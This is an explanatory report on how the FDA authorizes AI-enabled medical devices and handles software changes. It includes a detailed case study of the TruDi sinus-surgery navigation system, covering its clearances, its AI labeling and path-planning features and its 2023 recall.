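# The FDA's capacity to oversee AI medical devices and the Reuters investigation of February 2026

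## How the FDA authorizes medical devices that use AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and a growing number of those devices use artificial intelligence (AI). *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation published by the news agency Reuters on 9 February 2026, reported that the FDA was struggling to keep pace with these devices after losing specialist staff. Its main example was TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that was the subject of at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and other adverse events after its maker added AI. The investigation raised a question about the FDA's capacity because the American system relies on the agency's own reviewers. They judge most AI devices on test results that the maker has compiled, which usually don't include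 a trial on patients.

### What counts as a device

Under US law, a machine, instrument or piece of software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body by means other than chemical action. Software can qualify on its own, like a program that reads chest scans, or as part of a larger machine. The FDA treats a device as AI-enabled when at least one of its software functions uses AI. This usually means machine learning, in which developers train the software on examples (such as thousands of scans that doctors have labelled) instead of writing its rules by hand. As of September 2026, the FDA had authorized no device that runs on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026).

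Much health software falls outside the FDA's authority because Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, lists the software the Act excludes: software for hospital administration, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to any disease, electronic patient records, and programs that only store, transfer or display certain data. The Act also excludes some clinical decision support software, which gives a doctor recommendations about a patient, provided, among other conditions, that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Congress kept software that analyzes medical images inside the definition, which is one reason so much of the FDA's AI work concerns radiology.

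### Three risk classes

The present system dates from the Medical Device Amendments of 28 May 1976, which required the FDA to classify devices by how much control they need. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's guidance for industry and its own staff, gives the definitions of these classes.

Class I devices need only general controls, which are duties that apply to device makers at large, such as registering with the FDA, keeping records and following good manufacturing practice. Class II devices need more than that, and the FDA knows enough about them to write special controls for each type, which can include performance standards or patient registries. A device belongs in Class III when the FDA lacks the information to write adequate controls and the device supports life, is substantially important in preventing harm to health, or carries a potentially unreasonable risk. According to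 the Congressional Research Service, most AI devices so far have been in Class II, the moderate-risk class.

By law, a new type of device automatically starts in Class III, even if it poses little risk, and stays there unless the FDA reclassifies it or finds it equivalent to a device in a lower class. The comparison with older devices is therefore central to the system, because it determines whether a company may sell its product and which rules then apply.

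### Three routes to market

Premarket approval is the route for Class III devices. The maker has to show with clinical evidence, often from trials, that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The process is expensive, and Mesko counts only 21 AI devices that had gone through it by September 2026.

The De Novo route is for new types of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no comparable device on the market. The maker must satisfy the FDA that general controls, or general and special controls together, can reasonably assure safety and effectiveness. Only 40 AI devices have taken this route, but a device that the FDA places in Class II this way can then serve as the point of comparison for later devices of the same type. The FDA explained this in an order on radiology detection software, summarized in PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground*.

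Nearly everything else comes through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling, and may not sell until the agency has found the device "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, which regulators call the predicate. In Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 AI devices, or about 96%, took this route. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) put the share at a similar 98% for all devices needing premarket review.

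### How substantial equivalence works

The test for substantial equivalence comes from section 513(i) of the Act, and RAPath's *Substantial Equivalence Explained* gives it in full. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ from the predicate's, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

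Suppose one company sells a program that marks possible nodules on lung CT scans using rules its engineers wrote by hand. A second company trains a neural network to do the same job and applies for clearance with the first program as its predicate. Both programs have the same intended use, helping radiologists find nodules, but the technology differs, so the reviewers ask whether the difference raises new questions. They may well conclude that it does not, because either program can be judged by how many real nodules it misses and how many harmless spots it marks. The second company can test its network on a few hundred stored scans that doctors have already diagnosed and compare the results with the predicate's, without enrolling any patients.

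If the second company instead wanted its program to decide without a radiologist which patients need a biopsy, the intended use would change and the company could no longer rely on the comparison. The program would stay in Class III unless the FDA granted it a De Novo classification.

According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the 510(k) route lets a company rely more on the predicate's safety record and less on new clinical evidence. The FDA can still ask for clinical data. Its 2014 guidance provides for cases in which reviewers need clinical performance data before they can find two devices equivalent, so Mesko's statement that a 510(k) needs no new clinical trials is too broad. Reuters reports, though, that FDA rules require no testing on patients for most AI devices.

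As a result, little such testing is on the public record. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA listed in early December 2025. Of these, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial (one that enrols patients and follows them forward), and 3 had been evaluated on outcomes that patients would care about, such as death or readmission to hospital. Lunde attributes this partly to the reliance on predicates, and also to weak financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at many hospitals. The search covers only evidence that doctors can read, so it would miss studies that a maker gave to the FDA and never published. There may be a fair number of these, because the summaries the FDA releases leave out most of what an application may contain,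 according to the agency's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Even so, a test on stored scans can show that a program finds nodules without showing that patients do better when their doctors use it.

510(k) review is more than a formality. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes a letter of 1 April 2026 in which the FDA refused a petition to exempt several kinds of radiology software from it. The FDA had examined several years of clearances under one product code (its label for a narrow type of device) for software that helps radiologists detect or diagnose disease. It had put every one of those applications on hold before clearing it, in each case partly because the test methods or results were deficient. Many of the makers had taken a similar product through review before. This is the agency's own account, given to defend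 its role, and it covers only one product code. But if it is typical, the first version of an application is often not good enough, and the FDA needs staff who can see why.

### The argument over predicates

Alexander Everhart, a device regulation specialist who teaches at the medical school of Washington University in St. Louis, thinks comparison with older devices doesn't work for AI. Everhart told Reuters that makers satisfy the FDA's rules by citing earlier devices that had no AI capabilities. Presenting a new device as an update of an old one is a long-established practice, but Everhart says AI adds new uncertainty and the FDA's traditional approach is "not up to the task" of making sure that AI products work and do no harm. Everhart thinks the public is relying on manufacturers to do a good job.

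The objection is persuasive in the lung example above. Engineers can read hand-written rules and work out where they will fail, but they cannot do this with a trained network, which may perform well on the test scans and badly on patients unlike those in the test set or on images from another make of scanner. This is arguably a different question of safety, one that the older program's record does little to help the reviewer answer. However, Everhart's description does not fit every clearance. Once the FDA has authorized an AI device by the De Novo route, later applicants can cite that device and so compare one AI product with another.

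The Congressional Research Service reports, however, that some stakeholders see no need for new legal powers because the existing ones are flexible. Its example is the FDA's power to exempt a type of Class II device from 510(k) review. Discoveries in Health Policy (2025) explains that section 510(m)(2) of the Act allows this where other controls can reasonably assure safety and effectiveness. Makers can also get advance permission for certain later changes to their software. These examples show that the law is flexible, but mostly in allowing less review, and Everhart's complaint is that there is too little. A better reply would cite the special controls that the FDA can write for each Class II type and its power to ask for clinical data when bench tests leave doubt. Shapiro's article, whose subtitle calls substantial equivalence the right approach for most devices, defends the principle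 in general and dates from when the FDA had authorized fewer than 40 AI devices.

Andrew Nixon, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent agency, the Department of Health and Human Services, told Reuters that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product. Everhart would presumably agree that the standards are the same, but objects to the FDA treating AI devices like other products. Neither side disputes that the FDA can demand more from a maker whose data look weak. Whether it does so depends on a reviewer who understands the technology well enough to notice the weakness, which connects the argument about the law to the one about staffing.

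### How many AI devices there are

The FDA authorized its first two AI devices in 1995. Both used pattern-matching software to screen for cervical cancer. From then up to 2015, the agency authorized an average of two AI devices a year, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026). From 2023 to 2025, the average was 264 a year.

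These figures come from a list that the FDA keeps on its website. The agency did not at first treat AI devices as a separate category. According to Mesko, the Medical Futurist Institute went through past authorizations by hand and published a database a year before the FDA released its own list and cited the institute's work. The agency now updates the list every few months. *CDRH New* (2026), the log of the FDA's device center, records updates on 16 June and 4 September 2026. The latest decision in the September version dates from 29 June, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs. The Congressional Research Service's figure of about 1,450 dates from 10 June, six days before the first of these updates.

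| State of the FDA's list | Entries | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions through September 2025 | 1,357 | Reuters |
| Decisions through December 2025 | 1,430 | Lee and Youn |
| Early June 2026 | about 1,450 | Congressional Research Service |
| Update of 4 September 2026 | 1,614 | Mesko |

The September 2025 figure was about double the total through 2022. Mesko's yearly breakdown lists 335 authorizations in 2025 and 181 through the end of June 2026, so the pace seems to have held or risen slightly.

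All of these totals are approximate. The FDA compiles the list mainly by searching for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions, or by using a device's classification, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive. The search can miss a device if its maker never mentions AI in the summary. If the FDA has not yet published the summary, the device can be added only in a later update. The list can also overcount products, because each row represents an authorization. Lee and Youn point out that a device gets a second row when its maker obtains a new clearance for a revised version. For example, the brain-imaging program GBrain MRI appears under both 11 April and 22 August 2025. Nobody seems to have worked out how far the undercounting and overcounting cancel out.

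The FDA's list of AI devices also gives little information about what the devices do. It includes little beyond each device's name, company and review panel, with links to PDF summaries that cannot be searched together. Kavishwar and Lotter (2026) built a separate search engine for this reason, described in *FDA AI Search*.

Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the list's 1,614 entries, or 76%. Cardiovascular devices come next with 154. Radiology departments digitized their images early and built up large labelled collections on which developers could train software, and the big scanner manufacturers had a strong incentive to add AI to machines they were already selling. Lee and Youn calculate that radiology's share of authorizations fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025, though the number of radiology devices kept growing. The "radiology" label refers to the FDA panel responsible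 for the device, and the people who use it may work in other departments. For example, an emergency physician or a neurologist may act on a scan that radiology software has flagged as urgent.

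## Rules for changing the software of a device already on sale, 2017 to 2026

A 510(k) clearance applies to a device as it stood when the FDA reviewed it, but software makers keep changing their products afterwards. They fix bugs, patch security holes, add features and, if the product uses machine learning, retrain the model on new data. The Congressional Research Service points out that the FDA's system evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will then stay largely the same, an approach that suits AI poorly. The FDA's rules specify which changes need a new review, and the maker is the first to decide whether a particular change does.

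### The legal test

Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a maker must submit a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in the intended use. The maker may not sell the changed version until the FDA has cleared it.

The word "could" makes the test fairly strict, because a possible effect is enough even if the maker's own tests go well. An improvement counts as much as a deterioration. But the regulation does not say how large an effect must be to be considered "significant" or "major". In its guidance on applying the test to software, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the FDA acknowledges that it and the makers sometimes interpret these words differently. Elsewhere the FDA argues that the wording provides essential flexibility and that a fixed list of changes would be too rigid.

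The FDA had tried to clarify the test before, in guidance issued in January 1997 and a replacement issued in July 2011. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), device companies objected that the replacement would greatly increase the number of 510(k)s they had to file. In 2012 Congress withdrew the replacement by law and ordered the FDA to report on the subject. The FDA published the software guidance on 25 October 2017, together with *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), which covers other kinds of change. The agency stressed that it did not intend the software guidance to change policy significantly.

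The FDA still lists the 2017 software guidance as final. A new quality management regulation took effect in February 2026, but the agency considers its requirements substantially similar to those the guidance cites.

### The questions a maker answers

The software guidance is built around a flowchart. The guidance is not binding, so makers may use another method if they comply with the regulation.

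The maker has to compare the changed software with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k), however many updates it has released since. Ten small updates that each seem harmless may together cross the threshold, and the maker should then file a new 510(k). If the maker is changing the software to significantly improve clinical outcomes, to reduce a known risk or to respond to adverse events, the FDA thinks a new 510(k) is probably necessary whatever the answers to the other questions.

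Question 1 is whether the change is meant only to strengthen cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device. If so, the maker usually doesn't need a new 510(k).

Question 2 is whether the change only restores the device to the specification the FDA cleared. In one of the guidance's examples, laboratory software cuts a specimen's ID short when it encounters a stray "%" sign, which could attach results to the wrong patient. The specification already covered invalid characters, so the maker can fix the bug without filing. If the maker has to correct the specification itself, it goes on to the next question.

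Question 3a concerns new risks. A change is likely to require a new 510(k) if it creates or alters a hazard, or a cause of one, that could lead to serious harm, and nothing in the cleared device already reduces that risk to an acceptable level. Serious harm includes death, permanent impairment and any injury that needs professional treatment. The maker is supposed to judge the severity before taking safeguards into account. Software failures tend to be systematic, so the maker cannot use ordinary statistics to predict how often they will occur. If the maker cannot estimate the probability of harm, the FDA wants it to judge the risk by severity alone.

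Question 3b concerns safeguards, which the FDA calls risk controls. A change that adds or alters a safeguard needed to prevent serious harm probably requires a new 510(k), while adding a redundant safeguard probably doesn't. In two examples, a surgical robot stops when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. In the first, the maker relaxes the limit on how far the instrument's tip may move before the robot stops. The maker must file a new 510(k), even though its own analysis found the wider limit safe. In the second, the maker improves the calculation so that the robot makes fewer needless stops but still meets the original limit. The maker can then move on to the last question.

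Question 4 is whether the change could significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications directly tied to the intended use. The maker must file a new 510(k) if a laboratory analyzer works 20% faster because samples react for a shorter time, since the results might change, but not if it works 5% faster because it moves the samples more efficiently. The maker must also file when a change to the algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care affects how well the device detects them.

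A maker that has found no reason to file by this point in the flowchart still has a few other factors to consider. For example, a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the maker claims the same performance. The maker must also test the new version, and should go through the flowchart again if the results are unexpected.

If the maker concludes that an update does not need a new 510(k), it records its reasoning in a "letter to file", which it keeps, and can release the update at once. An FDA inspector can ask to see the letter. If the maker later files a 510(k) for the device, it should also mention earlier unfiled changes to details that the original application would have covered. Without an inspection or a later 510(k), the FDA may never learn of the decision.

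### When the FDA reviews the change

A maker that concludes it has to file may be able to use the Special 510(k), a shorter procedure that the FDA created in 1998 for changes to a company's own device. The FDA set out the current rules in *The Special 510(k) Program* (2019). A change qualifies if the maker either needs no performance data or can produce them by well-established methods, and if reviewers can judge the results from a summary. The maker does not send complete test reports, and the FDA aims to finish within 30 days, although the law allows it 90 days for a 510(k).

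Before 2019 the FDA routinely refused to allow a Special 510(k) for changes that might alter a device's fundamental technology. It now mainly considers whether the test methods are well established. When an application does not qualify, reviewers convert it to an ordinary (Traditional) 510(k), then often refuse to accept it because it lacks the full test reports.

One of the FDA's examples of a change unsuitable for a Special 510(k) resembles many AI products. A company wants its chest X-ray software to highlight, measure and characterize lung nodules. The change does not qualify because the new claims need clinical testing, and the FDA recognizes no well-established method for that testing.

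On average, companies wait longer than the 90-day limit. The 3,195 devices cleared in 2025 took an average of 146 days, with a range from 1 to 865, according to *FDA 510(k) Clearances*, an online tally of the agency's public files. Much of the difference is probably time that companies spend answering the FDA's questions, which does not count toward the 90 days. The average includes devices of every kind and both Special and Traditional 510(k)s, so the typical wait for a Traditional one is probably somewhat longer.

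The FDA's official performance figures also show some delay. Device companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return commits to goals for review times. The FDA reports that it missed the goal for total time to a decision on 510(k)s submitted in fiscal year 2024, a goal it shares with the industry. By September 2025, the outcome of 14 other review goals for that year was clear, and the FDA had met all of them.

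### Advance permission for planned changes

These procedures are awkward for a company that expects to retrain its model several times a year, because it has to file and wait each time the retraining could significantly affect performance. In 2024, as the FDA was completing its guidance on this problem, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt over time.

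In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA had proposed that a maker describe its future changes in the original application, and that the agency authorize them together with the device. Congress wrote this approach, called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), into law on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA issued draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. It reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). In the FDA's summary of the 2025 version, a plan has the same three parts as in 2024.

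The first part, the description of modifications, lists a limited number of specific changes and states whether the software will make them automatically and whether they will be the same at every hospital. The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the results a new version must achieve before release, and how the maker will inform users. The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the testing will keep the device safe.

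Suitable changes include retraining a model on more data of the same type and adapting it to images from another make of scanner. A plan cannot take a device outside its intended use. The FDA will consider plans that let a device update itself without human involvement, but it recognizes that these are more complex and suggests that makers limit the range of automatic updates.

Once the FDA has authorized a plan, the maker itself decides whether a change fits the plan and has passed the agreed tests. It records the result and releases the update, and the FDA does not intend to review the change again. If the maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes legally adulterated and misbranded, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction. Under section 515C, a company that cites the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version that the FDA cleared before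 any changes under the plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after a later 510(k) that includes the changes.

It is hard to tell how common these plans are. The FDA's public list of AI devices does not show which authorizations include one. In its 2024 guidance, the agency mentioned strong interest in the plans and said most of those it had reviewed were for machine-learning devices, but it gave no number.

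The four ways of handling a change differ as follows:

| Outcome | Who decides | What the FDA sees | What the public sees | Wait before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to file | The maker | Nothing at the time; the record if an inspector asks for it | No published record of the decision | None |
| Special 510(k) | The FDA, after the maker files | A summary of the tests | The clearance, usually with a summary | 30 days is the FDA's aim |
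| Traditional 510(k) | The FDA, after the maker files | Usually complete test reports | The clearance, usually with a summary | 90 days by law; the 2025 average for all 510(k)s was 146 |
| Change under a PCCP | The FDA authorizes the plan; the maker applies it | The plan in advance; records of each change on inspection | An outline of the plan; users should get updated labeling | None once the plan is in place |

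### Automatic labels on a CT scan

Suppose a company sells an FDA-cleared navigation system for sinus surgery. The system tracks the tip of the surgeon's instrument and shows its position on a CT scan taken before the operation. The company now wants to add a neural network that finds and labels structures such as the optic nerve and the carotid artery on the scan. This example is hypothetical, but TruDi is also a navigation system whose maker added AI after it went on sale.

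The first question is why the company is adding the labels. If it wants surgeons to injure fewer arteries, it intends a significant effect on safety and should expect to file. If it only wants to save surgeons the time of marking structures by hand, it can go on to the flowchart. A sales brochure that promised safer surgery would make it hard to argue that saving time was the only purpose.

Questions 1 and 2 are easy. The labels are not a security patch, and they were not in the specification that the FDA cleared.

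Question 3a, on new risks, is harder to answer. If the network puts the artery's label in the wrong place, a surgeon might cut into the real artery. The company's risk file probably already covers a surgeon misjudging where an artery is, because the tracking can also be inaccurate, but a labeling error is a new cause of that hazard. In a similar example in the guidance, a brain activity monitor gains an additional calculated measure. The maker has to file because an error in the new calculation could lead to a misdiagnosis, and the cleared device has no effective safeguard against it.

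A reasonable maker could still answer no, because the FDA accepts that safeguards already in a device may be enough to deal with a new cause of harm. The maker might point out that its instructions require surgeons to check the display against known landmarks and against what they can see through the endoscope. A more cautious maker would answer yes, because touching a landmark with the instrument tests only the tracking, and the system could pass that check with the artery's label in the wrong place. The cautious answer seems better, because the existing check was meant to catch a different fault.

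The company might also add a screen where the surgeon must approve the labels before operating. If the screen is needed to prevent serious injury, it is a new risk control, and under question 3b the company should file. If the company believes its existing safeguards are adequate and the screen is an extra, it can answer no. The answer therefore depends on how the company has described the risk in its records.

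Makers could also disagree about question 4, on clinical performance. One might argue that the tracking is as accurate as before and that the labels only change the display. The guidance has an example that seems to support this, in which software for a swallowed camera is changed to show four images at once instead of two, and the maker does not have to file. Another maker might answer that surgeons will rely on the labels to navigate, so their accuracy is part of how well the device does its job. The camera example is not very close, because showing more images adds no interpretation of what is in them.

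The company should probably submit a new 510(k). It could try the Special procedure if comparing the labels with outlines drawn by experts counts as a well-established test. But the FDA does not accept a summary when its decision depends on interpreting the images, and reviewers may well want to see the labeled scans, so a Traditional 510(k) is more likely. The company could include a PCCP to let it later retrain the network on scans from other makes of scanner without a new filing each time.

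### Whether makers should decide first

Much software maintenance is like the repair to the specimen IDs, and few people would want a hospital to wait months for it. Requiring the FDA to review every change would delay bug fixes and security patches that protect patients, and would leave its reviewers less time for new devices. The company's engineers know the code better than an outside reviewer does, and they have to test, approve and document each change whether or not the company files. A company that wrongly decides not to file is selling its changed device illegally, which gives it some reason to be careful. In 2011 the industry also objected to the number of submissions, and Congress intervened on its side.

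However, the company has a financial interest in answering no, because it can then release the update immediately, while a yes may delay the release by months. The CT example shows that many of the answers are open to judgment, so even an honest company under pressure to release a product may settle each doubt in its own favor. The FDA does not routinely collect letters to file, so it cannot tell how many AI changes have reached hospitals this way or how often its reviewers would have disagreed.

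In 2026 the FDA refused to exempt some radiology AI from review and reported that it had put applications on hold. Those holds are indirect evidence that makers overrate their own testing. However, the makers had chosen to submit those applications, so the holds do not show how well makers judge changes they consider minor.

The 2017 guidance also gives little help with machine learning, which appears in none of its 24 worked examples. Retraining a network can make it worse for some patients while its average accuracy stays the same, so a maker that checks only the average could honestly conclude that nothing significant has changed. The guidance's warning about rewritten core algorithms is relevant, but the FDA says only that such a rewrite may be significant enough to require a new 510(k).

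PCCPs cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, so a company can still document any change it considers insignificant in a letter to file.

One possible compromise is to extend a reporting rule for Class III devices to AI devices with 510(k) clearance. Makers of Class III devices can also introduce some changes without advance approval, but they must report those changes to the FDA periodically. Makers of 510(k) devices only have to keep a record of such changes. With periodic reports, the agency could see which updates the makers had judged insignificant, without delaying them. It would also need enough staff with the technical knowledge to read the reports.

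## How the TruDi navigation system gained AI features, 2018 to 2023

The TruDi Navigation System closely resembles the hypothetical sinus-surgery system whose maker wanted to add automatic labels. Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, brought TruDi to the US market in 2018 and added AI features in September 2021. The FDA cleared versions of the system in 2018, 2020 and 2023. The public clearance summaries never mention AI and do not show whether the FDA reviewed the AI features before surgeons began using them.

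### How the system tracks an instrument

The sinuses are air-filled spaces in the skull. In places, only thin bone separates them from the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries. An ear, nose and throat (ENT) surgeon operating through the nostrils can see what is in front of the endoscope, but not what is behind the bone. TruDi shows the position of the instrument's tip on a scan of the patient's head.

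*TruDi Navigation System*, a page from Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA files, contains the manufacturer's description of the technology. Before the operation, staff load a CT or MRI scan into the system's computer. A pad creates a weak magnetic field around the patient's head, and the field induces a current in a small sensor in the instrument's tip. The computer uses this current to calculate the tip's position ten times a second.

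The computer then works out which point on the scan matches that position, a step called registration. The surgeon touches points on the patient's face with a probe, and the computer matches them to the same points on the scan. A tracker on the patient's forehead lets the computer correct for later head movement. On the screen, an icon moves over the scan to show the position of the tip.

Even when the sensor works correctly, the icon will appear in the wrong part of the scan if the surgeon registers the patient badly or the forehead tracker slips.

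### The first two clearances

The FDA classifies TruDi as a stereotaxic instrument, which is a Class II device. The regulation for these instruments describes a rigid frame for positioning probes in the brain or another part of the nervous system. TruDi has no such frame, but the FDA had already cleared other magnetic navigation systems under the same classification.

The FDA cleared the first version on 10 March 2018 as K173628. According to Innolitics' *Acclarent ENT Navigation System*, this was a Special 510(k), and the predicate was the CARTO ENT navigation system. The company checked the tracking against a very accurate robot, simulated a procedure from registration to navigation, and tested the system on cadavers, but submitted no clinical data. The TruDi name was in use by July 2018, when the FDA cleared a set of instruments listed in 510k Database's *TruDi NAV Suction Instruments*.

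The FDA took longer to clear version 2 (K192397). It received a Traditional 510(k) on 3 September 2019 and cleared it 149 days later, on 30 January 2020, according to the 510k Database. The first version used only CT scans and was for operations in the nose and sinuses. Version 2 could also use MRI scans, and the company wanted to sell it for ENT operations at the base of the skull. The company therefore cited a second predicate, made by Fiagon GmbH, that already covered such operations.

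The company confirmed that version 2 was accurate to within 2 mm. In the simulated procedure its average error was 1.1 mm, larger than the 0.63 mm of the first version, which it replaced, but smaller than the 1.79 mm of the Fiagon system. The company did not explain the larger error in its summary but stated that the difference raised no new concerns, and the FDA found the devices substantially equivalent. The company again submitted no clinical data. The full summary, as republished by Innolitics, contains nothing about AI, automatic labeling or path planning.

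### TruSeg and TruPath

Acclarent (2021) announced a new software package for TruDi on 30 September 2021 and called TruDi the first and only ENT navigation system to use AI. The package contained two features, TruSeg and TruPath.

TruSeg finds structures such as the eyes and the brain on the CT scan and labels them, a task called segmentation. During the operation, the system alerts the surgeon when a tracked instrument comes close to a labeled structure. With TruPath, the surgeon chooses two points, and the software draws the shortest path between them that does not cross bone.

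Acclarent said the package used a machine-learning algorithm but did not specify what the algorithm did. Reuters reports that the software uses machine learning both to identify anatomy and to calculate the path. However, conventional methods can find a shortest path, so the software may use a trained model only to identify anatomy.

The announcement contains no figures on how often the labels are correct. Acclarent's president praised TruDi's "consistent accuracy", but the footnote to that statement cites an instruction manual from November 2018, almost three years before the launch. The only public accuracy figure for the AI features comes from a lawsuit, which alleges a goal of 80% for some of the technology.

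### Errors in tracking, labeling and path planning

When the tip of an instrument is touching the wall of a carotid artery, a 5 mm error in either tracking or labeling can make the screen show a safe gap between them. A tracking error misplaces the instrument's icon, while a labeling error means TruSeg has misplaced the artery's label. In either case, an alert that depends on the distance between tip and label may not go off.

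The tracking error could come from the sensor, the magnetic field, the registration or the forehead tracker, none of which depends on the AI features as Acclarent described them. Possible causes of the labeling error include the segmentation model and the scans used to train it. TruPath could also fail while the icon and the labels were both correct, for example by treating a thin sheet of bone as open space and drawing a route through it. Even without a malfunction, the path could lead a surgeon into danger, because Acclarent promised only that it would not cross bone.

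Companies often bundle several changes into one software update, so an update that adds an AI feature might also contain a mistake in the code that positions the icon. Tracking errors would then become more common just after the AI arrived, even if the AI worked well, so the date of an incident is weak evidence about its cause.

According to Reuters, most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Read literally, this describes a tracking error, but a surgeon who trusted a misplaced label might describe the problem in much the same way. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the system's data from the operation, such as the labeled scan and the recorded positions of the instrument's tip.

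### Version 3

The FDA received the application for version 3 (K231862) on 23 June 2023 and cleared it 28 days later, on 21 July. The 510k Database entry *TruDi® Navigation System V3* lists it as a Special 510(k) with no predetermined change control plan, so the company did not get advance permission to retrain or otherwise change an AI model.

The predicate was version 2. In the summary, available from Innolitics, the company lists a new archive for patient data, support for more instruments, a better hub for connecting them, sturdier cables and an optional touchpad. It also lists two software enhancements, "Segmentation manual editing" and "Path to Target 3D visualization".

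These two items seem to correspond to TruSeg and TruPath, although neither name appears in the summary. A surgeon would be able to correct the labels by hand and see the planned route in three dimensions. The company presented both as improvements, which suggests that the system could already label anatomy and plan a path. But version 2, as the company had described it in 2020, did neither. The table comparing the two versions also has no row for labeling or path planning.

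| | First version | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA number | K173628 | K192397 | K231862 |
| Cleared | 10 March 2018 | 30 January 2020 | 21 July 2023 |
| Procedure | Special 510(k) | Traditional 510(k) | Special 510(k) |
| Predicate | CARTO ENT | First version and Fiagon system | Version 2 |
| Average error in simulated use | 0.63 mm | 1.1 mm | 1.2 mm |
| Clinical data | None | None | None |
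| AI in the public summary | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The specification for version 3 was again 2 mm, now expressed as a root mean square. This kind of average gives extra weight to large errors but still allows some individual readings to be off by more than 2 mm. The company repeated the robot comparison and the simulated procedure but listed no cadaver tests this time.

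All of these accuracy figures measure how closely the system tracks the position of the tip. A robot test can show that the icon is within 2 mm of the right place, but not whether the software has labeled the right part of the scan as brain. The company also tested the software's functions as a whole, and these tests may have included the labels, but the summary gives no results for them. The 2 mm specification is therefore not evidence that TruDi's AI is accurate.

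### The recall of September 2023

On 21 September 2023, two months after the FDA cleared version 3, Acclarent began recalling TruDi systems running software version 2.3.1. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes the problem, which occurred when surgeons used that software with the TruDi Curette, a scraping instrument. According to Innolitics, the curette has a magnetic sensor in its tip and a shaft that surgeons can bend.

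The affected software showed the curette's tip in the wrong place. Acclarent warned that this could prolong an operation, damage the patient's sight or the base of the skull, or cause a leak of cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain. The recall covered 141 units in 29 states and Washington, DC. Acclarent told hospitals to keep their curettes but to stop using them with TruDi until they had installed version 2.3.2.

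The FDA put the recall in Class II, the middle of its three recall classes, which are separate from its three device classes. It uses Class II when a product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or when serious harm is possible but unlikely. The FDA still listed the recall as open in September 2026, which means the company had not yet corrected or removed every unit.

The FDA lists the cause as "Software Design Change", and nothing in its record connects the fault to TruSeg or TruPath. The AI features are an unlikely cause, because the fault was a tracking error that affected one type of instrument. A labeling model works on the scan, so its mistakes would appear with any instrument. A wrong setting for the curette in the new software is a plausible explanation, but the record has no technical detail to confirm it.

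The recall shows that a software change could disrupt TruDi's tracking with no known involvement of AI. The record does not include the date Acclarent released version 2.3.1, so readers cannot tell from it which earlier incidents could have had the same cause.

### The companies behind TruDi

The summary for version 2 lists Biosense Webster (Israel) as the manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. Biosense Webster is another Johnson & Johnson company, known mainly for systems that map the heart. Its Israeli staff wrote the summaries for all three clearances. According to Reuters, Acclarent has told the courts that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. The summaries support part of that claim, but none of the FDA records identifies who designed TruDi, wrote the AI software or trained the model.

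Acclarent also did more than a distributor usually does. Its employees were the contacts for all three applications, and it carried out the 2023 recall. When it launched TruSeg and TruPath, Acclarent called them its own "first-ever AI-powered ENT technology".

Integra LifeSciences bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, after the AI launch, the version 3 clearance and the recall. When Reuters asked Johnson & Johnson about the incident reports, the company referred the questions to Integra.

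### Whether the FDA reviewed the AI features before the launch

No public FDA record shows that the agency cleared TruDi's AI features before their launch. The FDA cleared version 2 twenty months before the launch, and the summary of that clearance describes only tracking and display. The application for version 3 came almost two years after the launch. When Acclarent announced the AI features, it did not mention an FDA clearance for them.

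The company's other TruDi filings in these years were for instruments. Innolitics lists a probe that the FDA cleared in March 2020. 510k Database's *TruDi Curette* and *TruDi Shaver Blade* record the clearance of those instruments in August 2020 and July 2022, respectively. The FDA spent 103 days on the curette, a scraping tool, and 104 on the shaver blade, so its reviewers may have examined the curette more closely than the software that labels the brain.

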